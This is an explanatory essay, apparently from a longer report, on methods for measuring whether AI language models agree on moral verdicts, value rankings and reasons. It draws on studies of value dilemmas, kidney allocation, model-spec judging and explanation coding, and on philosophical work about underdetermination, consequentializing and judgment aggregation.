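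Win rates are easier to interpret. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums and counted how often each value won against another. All three models favoured "exploration and growth" over "benevolence and connection". However, the study grouped 2,288 more specific values under just four headings, so models could agree on the headings and still disagree about many of the values within them.

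A more basic problem is that a model may have no stable ranking. If it judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than cruelty, and cruelty worse than disloyalty, no order fits its choices, but the Elo formula will still produce one. Wasson and colleagues tested for such cycles in 60 sets of choices, 12 from each of five models with reasoning switched off. In 36 sets, a single order matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. Only 8 sets had an order that the model followed with at least 90% probability in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

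A forced choice can also produce a ranking for a model that has no real preferences. In *Mind the Gap*, some small Mistral models answered almost all the LitmusValues dilemmas neutrally when that option was allowed, which left too few decisions to build a complete ranking.

### The weight of each attribute: who gets the kidney

Researchers can infer weights more precisely if they control how the options differ. Dickerson and colleagues did this in a kidney-allocation study presented at the 2026 FAccT conference. In one experiment, they described patients by age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission), which gives eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Each model judged every pair 30 times, and the researchers compared the results with the choices of 289 people.

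Pairs that set age against drinking, such as a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, show which attribute counts for more. People tended to favour the younger patient, while many models favoured the lighter drinker. Some models chose based on one attribute alone. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and would sometimes pass over a younger patient who both drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

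Dickerson and colleagues also found that every model agreed with people about which two types of patient should come first and which two should come last, so DeepSeek and Llama both put young light drinkers at the top and old heavy drinkers at the bottom. Their rules guarantee opposite choices only when a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker compete for a kidney. This happens in 4 of the 28 pairs, so the two models could agree on as many as 86% of the pairs even though their priorities differ.

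In an earlier experiment in the same study, models also disagreed about the direction of a preference. When two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer.

These weights apply only to the levels the researchers chose. A model that always favours a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old might give age much less weight if the patients were 30 and 35. The finding that DeepSeek puts age before drinking is therefore about the particular ages and amounts of alcohol tested.

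### Looking for disagreement on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts on a much larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write a user request for each pair that brought the two values into conflict. They also produced versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one of the values. One request, for an exciting story with no moral lesson about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, set responsible creativity against moral instruction.

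Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used this scale to score the twelve answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, which is how far they typically lie from their average. They calculated it for both values, kept the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. For example, six answers at 2 and six at 5 would give 1.5.

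Out of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced wide divergence among the twelve. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues built the scenarios to provoke conflict and made many of them harder by adding a user with strong views, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. A single outlier can also put a scenario over the threshold, since eleven answers scoring 6 and one scoring 0 give a standard deviation of about 1.7.

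The researchers also compared companies by asking Claude 4 Opus which values each answer expressed distinctively. Ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity were more common in answers from Claude models, efficiency and professional excellence in those from OpenAI's models, and emotional depth and critical thinking in those from Gemini and Grok. Other values, including business effectiveness and social equity, did not divide neatly by company. The comparison gives a good idea of how the companies' models differ but not of how much they have in common, because values that all twelve models shared would hardly have shown up as distinctive.

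### When everyone endorses honesty

All these methods depend on short names for values, and a short name can cover several principles. Two models that both endorse "honesty" may disagree about what counts as dishonest, how much honesty matters when it conflicts with something else, and when dishonesty is acceptable. A survey that only measures whether models consider honesty important will record agreement even if they differ on all three points.

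This can happen even with a detailed text. In another part of the stress test, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full OpenAI Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of these judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers found that most disagreements came from the judges interpreting the principles differently, not from overlooking something.

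One disagreement was about whether accuracy covers omissions. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model had supplied one. The judge o3 found the response acceptable because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model had declined. Claude 4 Sonnet thought it should have complied, because the Model Spec makes an exception for transforming text that users provide. Gemini 2.5 Pro defended the refusal under a different provision, which allows a model to push back when a request goes against the user's interests.

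There is some evidence that each model has a stable understanding of the value names. When Chiu and colleagues added definitions to their direct questions about the 16 values, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost the same rankings as before (rho = 0.976 and 0.991, respectively). But this compares each model with itself, so it doesn't show that the two models understand "truthfulness" in the same way. Definitions alone are also unlikely to remove the problem, because the judges of the Model Spec disagreed with each other even though they had the whole document.

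Researchers can learn more by replacing "honesty" with narrower statements, such as "it is wrong to mislead someone by leaving out an important fact". Models that agree on many such statements agree on more than the word "honesty". However, a statement covers fewer cases as conditions are added, and with enough conditions, asking whether a model agrees with it amounts to asking for a verdict on a particular case.

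Even if two models understand every value in the same way, agreement about the most important ones may not help much with everyday cases. Suppose they rank six values as follows, and each decides a case by whichever relevant value it ranks higher:

| Rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preventing harm | Preventing harm |
| 2 | Honesty | Honesty |
| 3 | Fairness | Fairness |
| 4 | Loyalty | Following rules |
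| 5 | Privacy | Privacy |
| 6 | Following rules | Loyalty |

The models share their top three values, and rho is 0.77. They order 12 of the 15 pairs of values the same way. Suppose Ruth notices her friend Paul leaving work half an hour early on Fridays. He has finished his work, nobody is worse off and nobody has asked her about it, but company policy says that employees must report early departures. The top three values are not at stake, so the verdict depends on whether loyalty or following rules ranks higher. Model A would tell Ruth to keep quiet, and model B would tell her to report him.

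As with verdicts, how often the models agree depends on the mix of cases. If all 15 pairs of values are equally common, the models agree in 80% of cases. If 60 out of 100 cases are like Ruth's and set two of the bottom three values against each other, the models agree in only 40%, even though neither model's ranking has changed. To predict how often two models will give people different advice, a researcher needs to know both how each model ranks the values and which values tend to conflict in the questions people ask.

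## How is agreement on reasons measured?

Two models may both condemn Ruth for missing the move but explain why differently. If one writes that she let Paul down and the other that she broke her word, a researcher has to decide whether these are the same reason. Some researchers avoid this problem by having models pick a reason from a fixed list or name an ethical theory. Others let models explain freely, then sort the explanations into categories or compare the texts directly. These methods all compare stated reasons, which may not be the ones that led to the verdict.

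### Picking reasons from a list

If every judge, human or AI, ticks reasons on the same list, a researcher can compare the ticks using *Jaccard overlap*:

Jaccard overlap = reasons that both judges picked / reasons that at least one of them picked

Suppose one judge picks harm and honesty as reasons, and another picks harm and respect. They share one of the three reasons they picked between them, so the overlap is 1/3. Identical picks score 1, and picks with nothing in common score 0. Judges who pick different numbers of reasons always score below 1. For example, a judge who picks only harm scores 1/2 against one who picks harm and respect, even if the first judge would also have accepted respect.

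Some overlap occurs by chance. If two judges each pick two of ten reasons at random, the second judge could pick any of 45 pairs. One is identical to the first judge's pair, 16 share one reason with it and 28 share none, so the average overlap is (1 + 16 × 1/3) / 45, or about 0.14. The average rises to 0.27 if each judge picks four reasons, and to 0.30 if each picks two from a list of only five.

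Models do not pick reasons at random, and if nearly all of them cite harm, their reasons will overlap more than random picks would. A researcher can estimate how much more by repeatedly comparing model A's reasons for one case with model B's reasons for a different case. Any overlap in these comparisons comes from the models' habits rather than the cases.

### Five hundred cases with reasons attached

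Machidon and colleagues, at the University of Ljubljana, ran the fullest comparison of this kind. They took 100 short cases from each of the five parts of ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open models.

In three of the five parts, judges chose reasons from a list. For everyday conduct, they used the ten principles described earlier. In the part on duties, the judge decided whether an excuse was reasonable and then chose its main status: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Judges who saw a moral issue could also tick principles from the same ten. In the part on justice, the judge decided whether an expectation was reasonable and chose one reason, such as "deserved" or "not deserved".

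The human annotators agreed with each other on 88% of verdicts, close to the leading models' 91%. Agreement on reasons was as follows:

| | Between people | Between leading models | Between open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conduct: principles (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Duties: principles (Jaccard) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Duties: status of the excuse (percent agreement) | 63% | 77% | 52% | 54% |
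| Justice: main reason (percent agreement) | 73% | 76% | 57% | 65% |

The leading models share reasons less fully than they share verdicts. However, their Jaccard overlap of 0.69 on principles can't be compared directly with their 91% agreement on verdicts, because the two measures use different scales. Two judges who choose between "wrong" and "not wrong" by coin toss will agree half the time, while two who pick pairs of principles at random will have an average overlap of 0.14. An average overlap is also ambiguous. A score of 0.69 could mean that two models picked identical principles in 69% of cases and had none in common in the rest, or that they picked identical principles in just over half of cases and shared one of their two principles in the others.

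The single-choice questions in the last two rows provide better evidence because they are scored by percent agreement, like the verdicts. The leading models agreed 77% and 76% of the time on these questions. These figures may be lower than 91% partly because the questions about reasons offered more options, and because the 91% figure covers all five parts of the test.

The leading models also agreed on reasons more than the human annotators did in all four rows, though only barely for justice. This comparison is more reliable because each row uses a single measure. The open models, however, agreed less than the annotators on both single-choice questions. The annotators had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so a more varied group might have agreed even less.

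Overlap between people and models was lower still on the principles, at 0.35 and 0.24. But overlap between people was only 0.42 and 0.27, so on duties a person's principles overlapped with a model's almost as much as with another person's. These figures also pool all seven models, so we can't tell how close the leading models came to people.

One case in the part on duties shows that a shared verdict can hide different reasons. Someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll. Every model marked it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but doesn't explain why the excuse fails. Irrelevance would also explain why "No because this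 car is blue" fails, although that excuse involves nothing morally wrong.

People chose "irrelevant" more than any other status (38% of the time), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. For everyday conduct, both groups cited harm most often. The models cited respect more often than people did (26% of mentions against 18%), while people more often cited promises and truthfulness. A model's agreement with people on verdicts poorly predicted its agreement with them on reasons. Claude and Gemini each agreed with the human majority on 89% of verdicts, but Gemini's mix of reasons differed from people's considerably more than Claude's did.

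### Which cases to count

When two judges give a verdict and a reason, there are four possible outcomes, because the verdicts may match or differ and so may the reasons. A study of language understanding, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), provides a worked example. Five annotators judged whether a statement followed from a written description, and also whether it followed from an image. The researchers took 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two versions, and compared each annotator's two answers:

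| | Similar reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 45 | 414 |

The study compares people with themselves and isn't about morality, but the same table can be used to compare two models. Reasons were similar in 33% of all 850 pairs. They were similar in 60% of the 391 pairs with the same label, but in only 10% of the pairs with different labels. The overall figure is therefore low mainly because the labels differed so often.

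Researchers should report agreement on reasons among cases with matching verdicts, because the overall rate also depends on how often verdicts match. Suppose two models give similar reasons in 60% of the cases where their verdicts match and 10% of those where they don't. If their verdicts match in 90 of 100 easy cases, they will give similar reasons in 55. If their verdicts match in 50 of 100 contested cases, they will give similar reasons in only 35, even though the 60% and 10% rates haven't changed. The Ljubljana study's figures for everyday conduct largely avoid this problem, because judges ticked principles only after calling an action wrong.

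*LiTEx* (2025), a language research paper that sorts annotators' explanations, uses the term "within-label variation" for the cell with matching labels and different reasons. Benjamin's overlapping consensus belongs in the same cell, and complete consensus in the one to its left. The cell for different labels and similar reasons is usually the smallest. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) gives an example of it, in which two annotators both relied on the fact that a text did not mention something. One concluded that the text contradicted the statement, and the other that it left the matter open.

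Looking only at cases with matching verdicts has a drawback because these tend to be easy cases, where the reason may be as obvious as the verdict. Researchers with enough data should also report a separate figure for contested cases where the verdicts happened to match.

### Asking models to name a theory

Some researchers ask models to classify their own reasoning. Madur had five models label each of their answers as utilitarian (judging by overall welfare), deontological (judging by duties and rules), virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. Every model labelled at least 75% of its answers either utilitarian or deontological, but the split between the two varied. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 had the highest share of deontological answers, at 41% to 45%.

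These labels are easy to collect and compare, but they are broad. Two models could both call their answer about Ruth deontological, one because she broke a promise and the other because she treated Paul disrespectfully. It is also unclear how well a label describes the reasoning it is attached to. When Madur searched the models' visible reasoning for words associated with each theory, the words did not consistently support the labels. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to place their reasoning on Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from self-interest to universal principles, and treated the answers only as a test of how models describe their own reasoning.

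### Sorting free text into categories

Models usually explain themselves in their own words. To compare these explanations, researchers *code* them, which means assigning each one to categories. People can do this, but in large studies another model usually does most of the coding and people check a sample.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They read about 100 answers and listed 16 reasons, such as saving the most lives, saving the vulnerable and obeying the law. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the reasons in the other answers. On a sample that people had also labelled, about 85% of the reasons Gemini assigned were correct (*precision*), and it found about 86% of the reasons that people had found (*recall*).

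Those are good scores, but errors add up when a researcher compares two texts. If two models cite the same reason and the coder finds it 86% of the time in each text, the coder will find it in both only about 74% of the time, assuming that its errors are independent, so perfect agreement would look like 74%. Errors can also raise measured agreement, because a coder that reads harm into every explanation will make all models look alike.

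Human coders agree more on some questions than on others. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, asked six models to describe their religious outlook, politics and personality in a sentence each. Two people coded the sentences, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for personality, 0.78 for religion and 0.64 for politics. Word lists are much cruder. The same researchers used two of them to sort models' explanations of moral cases by moral concern, and the results matched the concern each case was meant to illustrate only 56% and 57% of the time. Not all the mismatches were coding errors, since a model may explain a case of disloyalty by citing the pain it caused.

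Researchers also have to collect explanations in the same way from every model. Samway and colleagues found that reasons about consequences made up about 53% of the total when models explained their choice before making it, and about 62% when they explained it afterwards.

### Ten values and the length of the list

The largest coding exercise is in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo and colleagues. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 51,776 comments that gave a verdict and a reason. Ten models then judged retold versions of the dilemmas, each answering as many times as people had commented. A model built to extract values from text found 3,783 different value expressions in the human and model explanations. Software grouped these into 73 clusters, which five people revised into a final list of 60 values.

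The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's.

Russo and colleagues pooled the ten models, so this finding describes the range of reasons and doesn't tell us how often two models cite the same value for the same dilemma. But a narrow range makes matches more likely by chance. Based on the published percentages, two values drawn at random from the models' explanations will be the same about 10% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for people's. Some of this difference is expected, since thousands of people with different lives wrote the comments and only ten models wrote the explanations. The range also depends on the prompt. When Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values that people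 had cited on similar topics, the share of the top ten values fell from 82% to 51%.

The result of any such study depends on how finely its list divides reasons. The original 3,783 expressions listed "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother" separately, and few explanations would match on a list like that. The final list still separates care, compassion and well-being. If we merge those three, the chance that two random mentions by models match rises from about 10% to about 16%, even though the explanations are the same. Four of the five reviewers settled on the same final list, which is reassuring, but the software's clusters were barely distinct, so another team might reasonably have grouped the reasons differently.

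Grouping reasons into broad categories can make a disagreement look like agreement. Samway and colleagues grouped their 16 reasons under two theories, and "save the vulnerable" and "pick randomly" both count as deontological. Suppose a car can save either a child or an adult. One model saves the child as the more vulnerable, and another says that all lives are equal and tosses a coin. The models disagree on reasons, but a researcher who compares only theories would record agreement. Reporting agreement at both levels shows readers how much of it depends on the grouping.

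### Comparing texts by similarity

Some researchers skip categories and have software measure how alike two explanations are. An *embedding model* turns each text into a long list of numbers, designed so that texts with related content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*:

cosine similarity = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

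Measuring text similarity is fast, but two texts can be alike without giving the same reason. "She broke a promise that mattered" and "She broke a promise that hardly mattered" share most of their words but support different verdicts. Zhu and Lazar (2026) ran into this problem in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* when they compared lists of moral considerations written by philosophers and by models. They treated two items as potentially the same if their similarity was above 0.70, but warned that pairs above this threshold can differ in detail and pairs below it can express the same concern. They therefore rewrote the items to begin in the same way, which removed some irrelevant differences in wording, and had GPT-5.4 read the full lists as a second check.

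Cosine similarity can also be close to 1 for almost any pair of models. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, had GPT-4o score seven models' answers from 0 to 100 for their emphasis on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All the scores fell between 65 and 92, and the similarity between models was close to 1. Neuman and colleagues read this as "almost identical similarity", but any scores in that range would give a similarity close to 1. If one model scored 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70, and another had the same scores in reverse, their priorities would be opposite but their cosine similarity would still be 0.98. Subtracting each model's average score first would give −1.

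Before treating a similarity score of 0.80 as agreement, a researcher should measure how similar two explanations are when they support opposite verdicts on the same case. If that score is 0.78, most of the similarity comes from the shared subject matter.

### Noticing, weighing and combining

An explanation involves several steps, and two models may agree on one but not another. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, give the features weights that added up to 100, say why each feature mattered, combine these reasons into a judgment, and name any further information they would want.

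In the version of Ruth's Saturday where she drives her neighbour to a clinic, two models both mention the promise, Paul's wasted effort and the neighbour's need, so the Jaccard overlap of their features is 1. Model A gives these features weights of 50, 20 and 30, while model B gives them 20, 20 and 60. Adding up the smaller weight for each feature (20 + 20 + 30) gives an overlap of 70 out of 100. The models would probably reach opposite verdicts, and a study that recorded only which features they mentioned would not show why.

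Kilov and colleagues measured quality by having people compare pairs of answers and say which was better at each step. On 12 published cases, four of the six models did better than non-expert humans at identifying relevant features. On 12 new cases, in which the relevant features sat among irrelevant details, none did better and three did worse. On the new cases, no model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered. The people comparing the answers did not always agree. On average, 72% to 73% of them chose the more popular answer. With about ten people per comparison, choosing at random would produce a little over 60%.

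The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The difference between the two sets of cases still matters for measuring agreement. Most published cases are short and mention little besides what is morally relevant, so models will tend to cite the same features. Longer cases with more irrelevant detail allow models to differ in which features they pick out.

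Models may also leave out reasons that they would readily accept. Zhu and Lazar used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 68% to 72% of these points when they wrote open-ended analyses, and 84% to 89% when they wrote their own lists. The models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers' lists lacked. So if two models give different short explanations, they may still recognize largely the same points and have mentioned different ones.

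This seems to conflict with the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found, but they asked for a verdict and a concise explanation, which probably encouraged models to give only their leading reasons. Zhu and Lazar asked for everything relevant, which tests the reasons a model can recognise rather than the ones it puts first.

Coverage is also easier to achieve than Jaccard overlap. Suppose a philosopher lists 20 points and a model lists 40, including 17 of the philosopher's. The model covers 85% of the philosopher's list, but the overlap is 17 of 43 distinct points, or 0.40. Coverage may not separate models well either. A small 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended analyses covered far fewer.

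### Would a model give the same reason twice?

Self-consistency matters for reasons as well as verdicts. Oliver and colleagues gave six models the same 90 cases five times over a few hours. Each time, the model rated how wrong the act was on a five-point scale and justified its rating in one sentence, producing 2,700 justifications in total.

The ratings were fairly stable across rounds. Their intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between cases rather than between rounds, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. The study provides less evidence about whether the justifications were stable. Between 62% and 76% of each model's justifications fitted the moral concern that the case was meant to illustrate, but this doesn't measure stability. If a model cited the pain caused by the same disloyal act in all five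 rounds, its justifications would be perfectly stable but would never fit the intended concern.

In Madur's data, a model's three answers to the same question rarely differed in verdict, but they named different theories on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Switching on reasoning changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios and the theory on 9% to 19%, and every model changed its theory more often than its verdict. This is partly because there were six theories to choose from and only two verdicts. Even so, a model that names a different theory on a fifth of scenarios when asked again can't be expected to always match another model's theory.

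In the study by Kilov and colleagues, the average similarity between a model's repeated answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.82, which the researchers considered high enough to use only the first of five answers. For a study of agreement, it would be better to keep all five and compare them with each other and with other models' answers. If a model's reasons overlap by 0.70 with its own reasons from another run, an overlap of 0.69 with a different model's reasons is about as high as we could expect.

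## How can the same verdicts rest on different principles?

Two models can agree on every case a researcher tries and still follow different principles. A test contains a limited number of cases, but a principle also covers cases outside the test, so more than one principle will fit any set of verdicts. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where W. V. Quine argued that two theories can fit the same observations and explain them differently. Marius Baumann's 2025 book develops the idea for moral theories, with judgments about particular cases in place of observations.

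### Six cases that fit two rules

Consider two simple rules. Under the welfare rule, an act is wrong if the person could have done something else that would have left people better off overall. Under the promise rule, an act is wrong if it breaks a promise from which nobody has released the person. Here is how they apply to seven things Ruth might do:

| | Case | Breaks a promise? | Leaves people worse off? | Welfare rule | Promise rule |
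|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth promised to help Paul move but goes to the beach, and he carries everything alone | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | She promised to collect his medicine but watches a film, and he spends the night in pain | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | She promised to repay him by Friday but buys a coat, and he can't pay his rent | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | She helps him move, as promised | No | No | Not wrong | Not wrong |
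| 5 | He releases her from her promise because his brothers are coming, and she goes to the beach | No | No | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| 6 | She never offered to help, he has hired movers, and she goes to the beach | No | No | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| 7 | She promised to help but goes to the beach; he had forgotten the arrangement and hired movers | Yes | No | Not wrong | Wrong |

If model A follows the welfare rule and model B follows the promise rule, they agree on all of the first six cases, giving a kappa of 1, and disagree only on case 7. In the first six, Ruth breaks a promise in every case where she leaves people worse off and in no others, so the verdicts can't show which of the two a model responds to.

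Other rules fit the first six cases too. One condemns an act only if it both breaks a promise and leaves people worse off, and another condemns it if it does either. If ten other kinds of case are untested, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to fill in their verdicts, and each matches at least one rule that fits the first six cases. Most of these rules would be arbitrary, and a researcher could reasonably ignore them. But a preference for simple rules doesn't help with Ruth's case, because the welfare rule and the promise rule are both simple.

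### What 100 matching verdicts show

Testing can still put an upper limit on how often two models disagree. If they disagree on a share p of some kind of case, the probability that they agree on all of n randomly drawn cases of that kind is (1 − p)^n. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A researcher who finds no disagreement in 100 randomly drawn cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on less than about 3% of cases of that kind.

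If there are no disagreements, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so getting it below 1% takes about 300 cases. A single disagreement in 100 cases raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

The limit does not apply to other kinds of case. Models A and B will agree on every broken promise that leaves people worse off, however many a researcher samples, but disagree on every one that leaves nobody worse off. If these harmless breaches make up 1% of a mixed collection and the models agree on everything else, a random test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of showing no disagreement.

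The researcher must also draw the cases without looking at the verdicts. Madur sorted the scenarios by whether five models agreed, so the 79 on which all five agreed were certain to contain no disagreement. Applying the formula to those 79 therefore wouldn't show that the models disagree on fewer than 4% of such cases.

### Recasting one theory as another

The welfare rule and the promise rule give different verdicts on case 7, but some philosophers argue that quite different moral theories could give the same verdict on every case. Their argument concerns *consequentialism*, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. The promise rule looks like a rival to consequentialism because it implies that Ruth acted wrongly in case 7, even though nobody suffers.

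In a 1993 passage that Baumann quotes in the chapter *Going Algorithmic*, Jamie Dreier suggested how a consequentialist could reach the same verdicts as such a rival. The consequentialist takes the features of an act that are relevant under the rival theory and counts them as part of the outcome. A broken promise then makes an outcome worse in itself, so Ruth's trip to the beach has a worse outcome than helping Paul would have had, and the consequentialist can condemn it too. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts.

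The recipe needs a second step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates with three people. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Most people think that Abe should keep his promise, although two broken promises are presumably worse than one. Giving Abe's promise extra weight doesn't solve the problem because, as Baumann explains, the others would then have to break their own promises whenever this helped Abe keep his, and most people would reject that too. Consequentialists who follow the recipe therefore rank outcomes separately relative to each person, placing first the outcome in which that person keeps their own promise.

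The copying also works in the other direction, at least in principle. Benjamin Sachs points out that a non-consequentialist could turn every verdict of a consequentialist theory into a separate command, such as "don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar procedure as producing a shopping list, and Baumann agrees that such a list is barely recognisable as a moral theory. Portmore has a neater version for followers of Kant, who hold that we must treat humanity as an end in itself. They could insist that this requires giving everyone's interests equal consideration in maximising total welfare, and their verdicts would then be the same as a utilitarian's.

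Critics dispute both the claim that every moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart and the conclusions people draw from it. Campbell Brown argues that consequentialism can't match a theory that sometimes makes every available act wrong, because some outcome must always rank highest. Dreier replies that such a theory is implausible, while Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking in which each outcome is worse than another.

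Brown also questions whether the copying changes the original theory. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue, and they build a blue replica next door, your house is still red. Earlier critics, including W. D. Ross, objected to the copy's explanation of why acts are wrong. They argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, so its badness can't explain why it is wrong.

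Dreier goes further. He thinks that two theories with the same verdicts in every case differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. His reason is that our idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separated from our idea of what we should choose. Portmore disagrees because he thinks a moral theory also has to specify what makes acts right. If Dreier is correct, two models whose verdicts matched in every possible case would have no moral disagreement, but models that have matched on 100 cases could still disagree on others.

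A researcher can also use a counterpart theory without believing its explanation. Seth Lazar recasts his own non-consequentialist theory as a consequentialist one so that he can apply decision theory to choices under uncertainty. Similarly, Elo ratings of values may predict which action a model will choose, but that doesn't show that the model chooses by adding up values.

### What matters and how it matters

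Dietrich and List's *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) explains precisely how a moral theory can differ from its verdicts. It represents a theory by which properties of the options matter in a given situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh, or tie with, those of every alternative. Under the welfare rule, the only relevant property is how much welfare an act produces, and under the promise rule it is whether the act breaks a promise. A third rule might treat both as relevant and give more weight to promises.

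Some differences between theories show up in their verdicts. Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest is too polite to take the biggest slice of cake. If there are three slices, the guest may take the medium one or the small one. If the big slice is gone, only the small one is polite. No ranking of the slices themselves produces both verdicts, because the medium and small slices must tie in the first situation and the small slice must rank higher in the second. The guest's principle therefore has to refer to what else is on the plate. We could instead rank each slice together with the plate it came from, but that ranking would only be a list of the verdicts.

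Other differences in principle never show up in verdicts. Suppose model A holds that welfare matters everywhere, but that keeping one's word matters only in communities that take casual promises seriously. Model B holds that welfare matters everywhere, and so does whether an act breaks the kind of promise that the local community takes seriously. If they weigh these in the same way, their verdicts will be identical in every community. Dietrich and List prove that for any theory in their framework on which different properties matter in different contexts, there is another on which the same properties matter everywhere and the verdicts are all the same. We can't tell from verdicts alone which of the two a model follows.

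Their framework also affects how we should interpret inconsistent rankings. One example has three options: curing one young person of a fatal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. Some people would choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. No ranking of the three options fits these choices, but Dietrich and List derive them from a consistent theory, which favours greater total welfare unless an option is disrespectful. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the alternative is saving the young person's life, because that person would lose so much more than anyone else. If a model's choices between moral values go in a circle, as some did in the experiments by Wasson and colleagues, the model may be unstable, but it may also be following a principle that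 takes the alternatives into account.

### Three models and two majorities

It becomes harder to say what several models jointly think when their verdicts depend on more than one question. Suppose Ruth says "Sure, count me in" at a noisy party when Paul mentions his move. On the day, she drives a neighbour to a clinic instead. Three models accept that she acted wrongly if, and only if, her promise was binding and her excuse fails. They answer as follows:

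| | Was the promise binding? | Does the excuse fail? | Did she act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict one another, although each model's own answers are consistent. Most models answer that the promise was binding, and most answer that the excuse fails. Together, these answers imply that Ruth acted wrongly, but most models answer that she didn't.

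In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) start from a case in legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. If the court counts votes on liability, the defendant goes free. If it counts votes on the two premises and derives liability from the results, the defendant loses. The court could also keep the majority's conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises. List and Pettit call this conflict the *discursive dilemma*.

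The conflict is even sharper in another of List and Pettit's examples, where three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the plan if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the plan, even though two of the three accept each premise. List and Pettit prove that any procedure that shares certain basic features with simple majority voting can produce an inconsistent set of collective judgments from consistent individual ones.

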